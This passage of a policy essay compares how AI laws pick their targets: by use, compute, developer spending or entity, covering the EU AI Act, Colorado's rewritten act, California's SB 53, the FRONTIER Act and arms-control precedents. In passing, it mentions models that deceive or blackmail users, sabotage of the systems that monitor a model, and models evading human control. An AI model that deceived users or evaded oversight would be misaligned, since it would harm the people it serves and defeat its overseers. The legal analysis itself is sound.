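The argument from context can also support quite detailed regulation. In *Regulate Systems, Not Models*, Riggle criticises SB 1047, an earlier California bill with a threshold of 10^26 operations, arguing that a model is only a file on a disk until someone runs it inside a larger system, and that regulation should cover that system. A commentary in Fortune (2026) notes that no test before release can show what a model will do with a tool that does not yet exist, and proposes continuous evaluation in real settings. Wang and Barocas would examine the entire chain of risks for a particular use,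 including structural constraints outside the AI system. All of these proposals could impose duties before anyone has been harmed, which is much more regulation than a16z wants.

### Harm from small models

Another argument is that compute thresholds miss harmful systems that are small. Tech Policy Press' *Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance* argues that a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large general-purpose one, or more. It proposes that regulators consider a system's intended use and whether its training data suits that use. The employer in the running example could replace its general-purpose model with a much smaller one trained on its own past hiring decisions. If those decisions were biased, the small model would probably reproduce the bias, and no compute threshold would apply to it.

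This is a good argument for having rules on hiring software. It is a weaker argument against compute thresholds, since Heim and Koessler also think discrimination in hiring calls for rules on the application. A small model's mistakes in hiring are also weak evidence about whether a large model can help someone attack a power grid.

Some supporters of use-based regulation therefore single out dangerous areas in advance. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), would regulate applications in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure, but not the development of models. An IEEE Spectrum article of February 2026, *Don't Regulate AI Models. Regulate AI Use*, takes the same general position but adds a separate tier for dual-use hazards, meaning abilities with both legitimate and dangerous applications. This tier partly concedes the case for regulating by capability,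 because a dual-use ability is dangerous before anyone has chosen a use for it.

### Categories of use and harmful conduct

Howard and Perault both say they want to regulate use, but Howard would regulate a whole category of use. Every hospital that used AI for diagnosis would have duties, even if its system worked perfectly. Perault would punish harmful conduct, so a company would have no extra duties unless it defrauded, discriminated against or otherwise injured someone.

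Rules on conduct can be quite specific to AI. DeepLearning.AI's *Why the DEFIANCE Act and FTC Ban on Fake Product Reviews* praises two examples from 2024. The Federal Trade Commission banned fake product reviews, including those written with AI, but did not pursue the companies whose models could write them. The DEFIANCE Act, a Senate bill, would let people sue over sexual deepfakes of themselves. The article argues that a model cannot tell whether a request for help with a review comes from a real customer or a spammer. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point about phishing.

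Legislators sometimes start with a broad rule and then narrow it to harmful conduct. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that initially would have criminalized distributing any bomb-making information on the internet. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the version that passed applied only to people who knowingly aided a crime through their instructions.

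### The employer under the EU AI Act

The EU's rules for high-risk systems regulate categories of use. Annex III of the AI Act lists eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure, and names particular uses within each. Under employment, it lists systems intended for recruiting or selecting people, such as those that filter applications or evaluate candidates. An employer's screening tool is therefore high-risk even if it treats every applicant fairly.

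A system's classification depends on its intended purpose, as set out in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documents. Two products built on the same model can therefore be classified differently. A homework helper that only explains fractions would normally stay off the Annex III list, but one that grades pupils would be on it, because the list covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The ability to break into networks does not by itself put the security firm's testing tool on the list.

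A provider might try to avoid the Act's high-risk rules by describing its product as a general assistant. Article 25 partly addresses this problem. If an employer uses a general-purpose system that is not high-risk to rank job applicants, the employer counts as the provider of a high-risk system and takes on all of a provider's duties. A company whose staff start pasting CVs into a chatbot could therefore take on obligations meant for software makers without realising it.

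Article 6 exempts a system in a listed area from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for a human's assessment. Software that sorts applications by file type might be exempt. The exemption does not apply to systems that profile people, so a system that scores applicants on their predicted performance would remain high-risk.

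The company that makes the screening tool has most of the duties. It must run a risk management process, check its training data for biases, keep technical documentation, and design the tool so that it records events and a person can oversee it. The tool must also meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. The company must assess whether the tool complies before putting it on the market, and for hiring tools it generally does this assessment itself.

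The employer has fewer duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. It must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them. Under Article 86, a rejected applicant can ask for an explanation of the system's role if the decision significantly affected her. Companies that breach these duties face the same maximum fines as providers of general-purpose models, but the limit for small companies is the lower of the two amounts.

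These duties do not yet apply. The amendments of July 2026 moved the start date for the uses in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as machinery, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The Commission also missed the February 2026 deadline in Article 6 for guidelines with practical examples of systems that are and are not high-risk, and published a draft in May. The EU's capability rules will have been in effect for more than two years by the time its rules for the employer are due to apply.

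### Laws that already cover the employer

Until then, the employer is subject to ordinary law. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate on grounds such as race and sex, whether a manager or a program makes the selection. Using a model to write fraudulent investment offers is fraud, and a company that deceives customers with AI can face a consumer protection case. Perault therefore thinks governments should first pay for enforcement, including technical training for prosecutors, and add new laws only where evidence shows a gap.

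This approach works best when victims know what has happened to them. Someone who loses money to a fraudster usually finds out, but a rejected job applicant sees only her own result and may never learn that software ranked her, much less that it ranked women lower. She has a claim under discrimination law but lacks the evidence to bring it. Duties to notify applicants and keep records, which belong to the category approach, can make the conduct rule enforceable.

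Companies further up the supply chain can also face claims. In January 2026, Google and Character.ai, which makes a chatbot that plays characters, agreed to settle a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had used the chatbot heavily before his suicide. Homeland Security Newswire's *How Should AI Be Regulated* discusses the case and proposes a "harm-centered" approach. It would start from legally protected interests, such as privacy, equality and safety, and place obligations on the organisations and people whose systems can threaten them. This is broader than a16z's approach because a developer could owe these obligations even when a user also did something wrong.

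In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) object to relying so much on old law. They compare it to the shortcuts programmers take to meet a deadline, which make the software harder to change later. Governments build up a similar "regulatory debt" when they apply laws written for other purposes and industries to new technology companies. They want Congress to set up an expert agency to enforce testing and transparency rules, encourage competition and protect data. Their objection is stronger for data collection and market power than for fraud, where it makes little difference whether the fraudster used AI.

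### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado's 2024 act was the main American attempt to regulate a broad category of AI uses. It covered systems that were a substantial factor in consequential decisions about matters such as jobs, housing, education and health care. The act never took effect because legislators postponed its start from February to June 2026 and then replaced it with SB 26-189, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 14 May 2026. The new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

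Colorado's new law covers automated decision-making technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. It drops the earlier act's annual impact assessments and its duty to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties. Only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*.

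The new law also changes liability. Under the old act, liability was joint and several, which generally lets a claimant recover the whole loss from any one responsible party. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new law divides liability according to each party's fault, and limits a developer's liability to uses the developer intended, marketed or agreed to by contract. If the employer bought a general writing assistant and used it to rank applicants, the developer would be much better protected than if it had advertised the product for hiring.

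The new law still regulates a category of use. An employer who screens applicants with such software has duties even if no one suffers discrimination. Morrison Foerster (2026) describes the law as lighter but still broadly applicable to AI in consequential decisions. Colorado thus reduced companies' duties much more than the number of companies covered.

### Whether use rules are the lighter option

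Colorado's experience supports the objection that use rules are not the lighter form of regulation. A rule on hiring software applies to every employer that uses it, whereas a threshold of 10^26 operations applies to only a few developers. According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, opponents of the 2024 act warned of significant costs for companies with employees or customers in the state, and many people in the technology industry expected some companies to avoid doing business there. These were predictions from interested parties about a law that never took effect, so they don't show what it would have cost, but they were part of the pressure that led legislators to rewrite it.

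In a similar dispute in 2024, the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional's *What GPT-4o illustrates about AI Regulation* responded to a writer who had called regulation by "use" or "risk" a dogma that sounds friendly to markets but often covers far more than rules on models would. It argued that legislators should regulate conduct, and used the EU's AI Act to show what goes wrong when they don't. The Act forbids systems that infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. One company might use such a system to punish employees who seem unenthusiastic, and another might use it to help nervous staff practise presentations. The ban covers both uses, while a rule on conduct could be limited to the first.

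The writer replied to Hyperdimensional that this proved his point, since the EU's rules were far too broad. He agreed that a rule on conduct would be better, but said it would still be broader than a compute threshold and largely irrelevant. He favored thresholds because they identify the leading laboratories for oversight, which a ban on mistreating employees does not do. His reply seems right on this question, because a government can punish misconduct by anyone and still require a few developers to report what they are building.

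In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that classifying all AI use in hiring or insurance as "high-risk" may be a mistake, because risk can vary more between tasks within a field than between fields. An insurer, for example, might use AI to decide claims or only to read scanned forms. The EU's exemption for narrow procedural tasks solves part of this problem, but a company still has to work out whether it qualifies and document the answer.

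Restricting the law to harmful conduct removes most of the burden from careful companies, but it also removes the duty to check for harm beforehand. An employer would not have to test its screening tool for bias, and might have little reason to if applicants rarely sue. A court can order compensation or another chance at the job after a hiring mistake, but it has no comparable remedy for a mass-casualty attack, and it is much less clear that the threat of punishment would deter one. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that regulating either uses or models may fail to address the most distinctive risks of frontier AI, and that a statute should cover large developers instead.

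## Regulating the developer, and laws that mix triggers

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan wrote the Carnegie proposal, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), before Ball joined the White House science and technology office. It would apply the law to the few companies that build the most powerful systems, of which they count five to ten in the United States. The duties could then cover anything risky that such a company does, including things that have little to do with a particular model. The proposal covers only frontier AI, not narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims, and it leaves room for some rules on models and uses.

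### The case against both targets

Capability triggers are based on the assumption that the danger lies in a single model. But developers now combine several models with other software, and the combination may do things that none of its parts can. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models, where one is a very capable agent with no unpublished knowledge of biological weapons and the other is much weaker but has that knowledge. The two together could be alarming even if neither is alone. Similarly, hundreds of small models working in parallel could each stay below a compute threshold that one large model would cross.

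Compute thresholds also go out of date. In September 2024, the month California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1. It improved mainly because OpenAI had trained it to reason before answering, not because it was the much larger successor to GPT-4 that many people had expected, and it did better the longer it could think. A smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. They expect later frontier models to pass any threshold set today, but in time so will many less remarkable models, and a regulator with few experts would have to spend time on all of them.

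Legislators also have to define what counts. A developer might use a model above the compute threshold to discover a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the second model should count because the first one helped to create it, and whether the answer changes if human researchers also contributed. They worry that several American states could answer such questions differently, and that companies would have a reason to plan their training around the answers, though they don't claim that the questions are unanswerable.

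A law could avoid proxies by applying to any model with a clearly dangerous ability or tendency, such as a strong inclination to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that this would give developers a reason not to look for such traits, since finding one would bring them under the law. They also want regulation to help governments learn which abilities are dangerous and how to detect them, and a law can't do that if it applies only once those things are known. They would still consider such a trigger for a model that plainly shows highly dangerous behaviour, but would draft it cautiously.

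Their main example of a use rule is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that affects people's access to jobs, insurance, education and other services. The bill defined a "decision" so broadly that, on Ball and Ramakrishnan's reading, a small business might have needed both documents to advertise a job on social media, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A court might have rejected that reading, but a company worried about it would probably have sent every proposed use of AI to senior managers for approval. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite the researcher Jeffrey Ding, who argues that most of the economic benefit of a general-purpose technology comes from many people trying it out themselves.

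HB 1709 was an unusually broad bill, and Colorado's rewritten law suggests that legislators can reduce such burdens without abandoning use rules. Ball and Ramakrishnan's other objection is harder to answer by redrafting the law. If a model deceives or blackmails the person using it, that person is a victim and usually can't detect or correct the problem. The model's tendency to do this arose during training, which only the developer controls.

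### A trigger based on research spending

Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording for a statute. It would cover any person or company that spent more than $1 billion on certain AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The research must aim at models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks, with reasoning comparable to or better than a typical person's. A carmaker that spent several billion dollars on driving software alone would probably fall outside the definition. The $1 billion figure is an example, and legislators could count spending on computing instead of all research spending.

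Ball and Ramakrishnan claim that the main advantage of regulating the developer is stability, because frontier companies change much more slowly than their models. Legislators without technical training can also follow a company's budget more easily than its training methods. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with finance. American drug law mostly regulates individual products, which take years to develop, and nothing the manufacturer does after shipping them makes them riskier. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if its internal processes fail, so much of financial regulation applies to the institution. The comparison with banks suits a model that the developer keeps on its own servers and updates every few weeks. A model whose weights anyone can download is closer to a shipped drug, although other people can modify it.

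An entity trigger also covers activity that no rule on models would reach. A foreign government might steal a company's poorly guarded training method. A disloyal employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model's behaviour, or the company might quietly abolish the committee meant to prevent such sabotage. Testing the company's models would not reveal these failures in how it is run.

The same is true of much internal deployment. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a powerful model to trade on financial markets without offering it to anyone. The danger depends partly on the model and partly on the strategies, staff and other software the developer combines it with. In the running example, the developer used its model to write code and design experiments before the first sale. A law triggered by release would have imposed no duties on the developer during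 that period, whereas the spending trigger would already have covered it.

Ball later drafted a federal law on these lines. Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, where he explains the draft, gives the example of Safe Superintelligence, Inc., which spends heavily on research and intends to release nothing to the public until it has built a system far more intelligent than people. A use rule would not cover the company because it has no product, but a trigger based on research spending would require it to say how it evaluates and limits its risks. Character.AI, the chatbot company in the Garcia lawsuit, probably spends too little on research to meet that test. Ball would cover companies like it based on their number of monthly users, and would instead require them to publish how they intend their models to behave and what they change for children.

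The entity approach also makes some duties easier to write. A law that requires a report with each new model has to define "new model", which is hard because developers constantly adjust, combine and retrain old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on any major new capability or dangerous tendency it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. It would also report any decision likely to produce a large gain in capability, whether or not it calls the result a new model. The company still has to test its models' capabilities, and people can still disagree about the results, but the disagreement no longer determines whether the law applies.

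### Small firms with dangerous models, and large firms with harmless ones

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor, Gavin Newsom, requested in September 2024, is the most detailed official comparison of triggers. It describes four kinds of threshold. The first measures the developer, for example by its number of employees. The second measures the compute or money used to build the model. The third uses the model's results on tests, such as tests of its skill at finding software vulnerabilities. The fourth uses the model's impact, such as its number of commercial users.

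Bommasani and colleagues recommend choosing the kind of trigger that matches the law's purpose. A law meant to protect start-ups might exempt companies with few staff, while a law against misuse might rely on tests of dangerous abilities. They also ask when each quantity becomes known, how well it can be measured and whether outsiders can check it. A developer can estimate its compute before training starts, but it learns the test results only once the model exists and the number of users only after release. A law whose duties depend on the number of users therefore cannot easily govern how the developer chose its training data. Outside checks are important because companies may otherwise decide for themselves that a law does not apply to them. Bommasani and colleagues say this undermined an earlier AI rule in New York.

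Bommasani and colleagues agree with Heim and Koessler that compute works best as an initial filter. Test results and impact are closer to what legislators care about, but experts don't yet agree on which tests to trust, and the developer of a freely downloadable model may not know who uses it. Bommasani and colleagues are most sceptical of general thresholds based on the developer. A threshold based on company size could miss DeepSeek, a small Chinese company that built highly influential models, as well as Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, which may also be small by headcount. It could also cover a large, established company in another industry that was only trying AI out.

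Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger avoids the second half of this criticism because it counts only spending on general-purpose AI research. A bank with 100,000 employees and an experimental chatbot would not meet it. But the DeepSeek problem remains, because the sample statute would not apply to a company that built a dangerous model while spending less than $1 billion a year.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, entity-based regulation will still be necessary for the leading companies but may not be enough. A second set of entity rules might work while only a manageable number of firms could build such models. After that, governments might consider strict limits on using or possessing powerful models. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such limits as a serious risk to personal liberty and doubt they would work without close international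 cooperation. They would instead put money into protecting critical infrastructure, and they admit that they have no very good answer to the rest of the problem.

The opposite error is to regulate a large company whose models are harmless. A developer that spent $2 billion on general-purpose AI would meet the test even if it produced something mediocre. How much this matters depends on the duties the law imposes. Ball and Ramakrishnan list options ranging from regular disclosure to the licences and continuous inspections that apply to nuclear power plants. They favour some transparency but otherwise don't choose between the options. A company that can spend $2 billion on research can afford to publish its safety procedures, but requiring it to get a licence for a harmless product would be much harder to justify.

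US Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act, which she released as an outline on 1 October 2026, goes well beyond disclosure. It would require every AI company to obtain a federal charter and renew it every ten years, and any company worth $1 billion or more would need the approval of Congress. High-risk systems would need federal approval before release. The outline does not define "AI company", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). This omission matters more than it would in a disclosure law, where a vague definition would cause some unnecessary paperwork, because the definition would determine whether a business needs a charter to operate.

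A company might also try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think courts and regulators could handle this, since banking and labour law already have tests for when to treat companies under common control as one. An attempt would also be easy to notice, because so few companies work at the frontier.

### From SB 1047 to three state laws

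California's legislature had already combined two triggers in SB 1047, both based on the model. The bill had a compute threshold, and an amendment added a minimum computing cost of $100 million so that the law would not spread to ordinary models as chips became cheaper. Developers would have had to write safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", meaning certain outcomes with mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The state attorney general could have sought damages if a developer's failure to meet these duties caused such harm.

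In his veto message of September 2024, Newsom objected to this choice of target. He wrote that the bill did not consider whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. He added that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as those the bill covered, and that it would apply strict standards to even basic functions of a large system. His first point is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety depends on context.

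A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, whose trigger does not depend on those things either. It kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added a test of the developer's revenue. The duties changed more. SB 53 relies on publication and reporting, and has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care against critical harms. Newsom's argument about deployment therefore had little visible effect on the trigger, and the law he accepted mainly differed in placing lighter duties on developers.

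New York and Illinois followed with related laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI helped shape both before they passed. It also reports that OpenAI's chief of global affairs called the strategy "reverse federalism," meaning that if enough states pass similar laws, they amount to a national standard before Congress acts.

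| Law | Who it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days; large developers also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk; protection for whistleblowers |
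| New York, RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models, with the same compute and revenue tests after amendment | Publish safety information and report incidents within 72 hours to a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | Frontier safety measures, with annual independent audits of compliance from 2028 |

California's SB 53 uses a compute test to identify advanced models and a revenue test to spare small companies the heaviest duties. A firm with $100 million in revenue that trained a model above the compute threshold would have to report on it at release and disclose incidents, but would not need to publish a framework. This makes sense if the law's purpose is to avoid burdening start-ups. It is less suited to identifying danger, because revenue comes from selling products. Safe Superintelligence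 has investors but no public product, so it could train a highly capable model and remain a small developer under the law. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's spending test, it would count as a large one.

Utah's HB 286 added a use trigger to the same combination. It had the same compute threshold as SB 53 and reserved its heaviest duties for developers with annual revenue of $500 million or more. Such a developer would also have needed a plan for protecting children if it ran a chatbot with a million monthly users that children could foreseeably reach. The bill passed a House committee without dissent in 2026 but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The legal design was workable because each trigger had its own duty, and the child-protection duty depended on who was likely to use the product.

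South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, has separate tracks for use and compute, much as the EU's law does. One track covers "high-impact" AI in listed areas that include health care, energy, hiring and loan decisions. The employer's screening tool would fall under this track whatever its size. The other covers systems whose training compute reaches a threshold set by government decree, currently 10^26 operations. Their operators must identify and reduce risks throughout the system's life and monitor safety incidents. The decree also regulates by company size, requiring foreign firms above certain levels of revenue or Korean users to appoint a local representative. Fines are capped at 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose them for at least the first year. The Act therefore applies broadly but puts little financial pressure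 on large developers, whereas California's penalties can reach $1 million for a single violation.

### Separating how a model is built from how people use it

In the United States, the distinction between models and uses has also become a way to divide power between Congress and the states. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have barred states from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years but left them free to regulate use and deployment. It would instead have given federal duties, including a public safety framework, to developers of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Licensed auditors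 would have checked their compliance every six months, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

This division is easy to apply in extreme cases. Colorado could still require an employer to tell applicants that software ranked them, but no state could require a licence for a large training run. Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, describes states as keeping authority over activities at or after a model's deployment, so the test depends mainly on when an activity takes place.

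Many rules affect both development and deployment, however. Trahan's office said the draft would override a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of another that requires watermarks in AI-generated content. A developer chooses its training data long before release, but the summary is for people interested in a product already on the market. A watermark appears only when someone uses the system, but engineers have to design it beforehand. Either rule could reasonably be classified as regulating development or deployment.

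Suppose a state required that chatbots for schoolchildren never encourage self-harm. The tutoring company could try to comply with a filter. If the filter kept failing, retraining the model might be the only remedy, and the developer could then argue in court that the state was in practice regulating how it builds models. The word "specifically" would help the state, because its law requires a result and contains no rules about training. But 203 state legislators from 42 states wrote to Congress in June, warning that technology companies would use such a clause in court to attack state measures.

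Internal deployment is the hardest case to classify as either development or use, because when the developer in the running example uses its model to design experiments for the next one, it is doing both. If "deployment" means giving other people access, the model could work inside the company for a year without being deployed, and a state law about that work might count as a rule on development. The draft did at least require the developer's own framework to cover risks from internal use, including a model getting around human oversight.

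Ball's federal proposal divides the subject by who is regulated instead of by time. For three years it would stop states from passing laws that regulate AI developers on pricing, discrimination, disclosure or mental health. A state could still decide how therapists use AI, or forbid certain uses in its schools. This is simpler because a court has to ask only who has the duty, but it becomes harder when a company is both developer and user, or when an employer retrains a general model on its own hiring records. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of whether clauses meant to preserve privacy and civil rights laws would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

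### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan later split their draft into 11 bills for different committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). They introduced the safety rules separately on 23 July as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. This version replaced the general distinction between development and use with a list of subjects on which states could not place new substantive obligations on AI developers: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect minors, enforce general laws and set rules for their own purchases. A judge could apply this list more easily than the June wording. California's law on training data would have a better chance of surviving under the list, because it does not obviously concern catastrophic risk.

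The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses a combination of compute, revenue and spending to sort companies into three tiers. The compute total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training. Companies in a higher tier also have the duties of the lower tiers. The duties in the table follow the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

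| Tier | Trigger | Duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when deploying a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Also had over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an annual audit; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
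| Very large frontier developer | Also had over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending over the past 36 months | Hire a licensed outside body for continuing assessment of whether its safeguards are adequate |

The spending tests draw partly on the entity approach, and the bill combines the figures of affiliated companies so that a developer could not avoid the tests by creating subsidiaries. But a company moves up a tier only if it meets both the revenue test and the spending test. Safe Superintelligence could spend several billion dollars and stay in the lowest tier as long as it had almost no revenue. Its main duty in that tier would be to report on deployment, and only once it gave others access to a model. The $50 million revenue test is low enough that most companies with substantial sales would meet it, and its main effect on a heavily funded laboratory would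 be to exempt it if it had no customers. Removing the revenue test would bring the bill closer to Ball and Ramakrishnan's purpose.

The regulator, a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, would review the thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The bill requires the under secretary to consider improvements in algorithms and hardware. As with the EU's threshold, those improvements can be a reason to lower the thresholds as well as to raise them, but only Congress could lower the ones in this bill.

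The bill's strongest power applies to companies of any size. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a risk that the model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading human control. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. Anthropic's draft bill also ties the power to halt a model to imminent harm above fixed thresholds.

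Such conditions protect developers from a government that wants to stop a model for political reasons. They also delay use of the power until officials can show that a disaster is close. Harm spread over thousands of small incidents would not count, however large the total. The order can reach only frontier models, so the secretary could not use it against a dangerous model below the compute threshold.

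On 19 November 2026, Trahan outlined revisions that would address part of this problem. Federal officials could order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, independent verification would cover more companies' safeguards or activities, and the Commerce Department would have an Office of AI Security. The revised bill would also require disclosure and audits when a company relies on AI systems, with few people involved, to build their successors (recursive self-improvement), according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Because that duty would depend on what a company does with its models internally, it resembles a use rule with the developer as the user, but it would cover an activity that most use rules omit.

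Trahan would also let states keep stronger laws. Under this "floor preemption", federal law would override only state rules that protect people less than the bill does. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that technology companies have been asking for a single national standard, which a floor would not give them. Someone would also have to decide whether a state law that is stricter on one duty and weaker on another is more protective overall. Illinois, for example, requires annual compliance audits, while New York sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

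Trahan had not released the full revised text by the end of November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without him in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers. That Congress convenes on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects Democrats to press for frontier-model legislation, but considers its scope and timing uncertain while a Republican holds the White House.

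## Item lists and end-use controls in arms control

Long before anyone proposed a law on AI, governments used arms control to restrict both items and their uses. An item list covers goods, software or substances with particular technical properties. An end-use control, or catch-all control, can cover any export, listed or not, if the buyer will put it to a forbidden use. In *"Catch All" Controls*, a talk he gave as a US Commerce Department export official, Nilsson (2000) explained that these controls depend on who will use a product and for what, not on what the product can do.

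### How a list defines what it covers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 states, including the United States, Russia and most of the EU, that agree on a common list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The list has legal force only where members write it into their own law, because the arrangement is not a treaty. Every member must consent to new entries.

Many entries consist largely of measurements, so an engineer can apply them without knowing anything about the customer. One covers materials designed to absorb near-infrared light with a wavelength between 810 and 2,000 nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs American dual-use export controls, once converted those limits from frequencies to wavelengths. It expected no change in the number of licence applications, because the new numbers described the same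 materials.

The US Commerce Control List includes the Wassenaar entries, entries from similar groups that cover missiles and nuclear, chemical and biological goods, and some that the United States controls alone. Each entry has a code and one or more reasons for control. Code 6A007 covers instruments that measure gravity, which are controlled for national security, missile technology and anti-terrorism reasons. The exporter looks up those reasons in a chart of countries, where an X means that the sale needs a licence. The same instrument might therefore need a licence for one country but not for another.

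The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lists chemicals in three schedules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the convention's inspections. Under the guidelines in the OPCW's *Science for Diplomats Annex on Chemicals with Functional Group Table* (2019), states consider a chemical for Schedule 1 if someone has developed or used it as a weapon, or if it otherwise has a high potential for prohibited use. Some entries name a single substance, while others cover a family of chemicals with a similar structure. The OPCW explains that family entries extend monitoring to related chemicals without a separate entry for each.

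Unlike the Commerce Control List, these schedules identify the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. They do not determine what counts as a chemical weapon.

### Controls that follow the purpose

Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons mainly by purpose. It covers all toxic chemicals and the chemicals used to make them, except when they are intended for purposes the treaty allows, such as industry, medicine or protection against attack. Lawyers call this the general purpose criterion. In the OPCW text of the article, the exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". This condition gives inspectors something to measure. For example, a laboratory does not need several tonnes of nerve agent to test gas masks.

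The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 relies even more heavily on intended purpose. Article I bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no justification for protective or other peaceful purposes. The prohibition is broad, but the treaty has no schedules and no inspectorate, so there are very few means of detecting violations.

Under export law, by contrast, a company may export without a licence unless the rules specifically require one, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Prohibitions*. Part 744 of the US Export Administration Regulations adds licence requirements based on how an item will be used. Under the Bureau's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*, nobody may export any item subject to the regulations without a licence if they know that it will help someone design, make, stockpile or maintain chemical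 or biological weapons. This applies even to ordinary laboratory glassware. Other sections cover nuclear weapons, missiles, and military users in particular countries.

The reach of end-use controls depends heavily on how the rules define "know". Since 1996 the American definition has included awareness of a high probability, which officials can infer from a person's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts, according to NYU Compliance & Enforcement. An exporter who suspects something and deliberately avoids confirming it can therefore still be treated as knowing it.

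The EU's equivalent is Article 4 of *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2021). The 2009 regulation it replaced had a similar catch-all. An exporter needs authorisation for an unlisted item if its national authority has notified it that the item is or may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or the missiles that carry them. Article 4 also covers military uses in countries under an arms embargo. An exporter that knows of such a use but has not been notified must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence. Under the American rule, the exporter's knowledge alone triggers the licence requirement.

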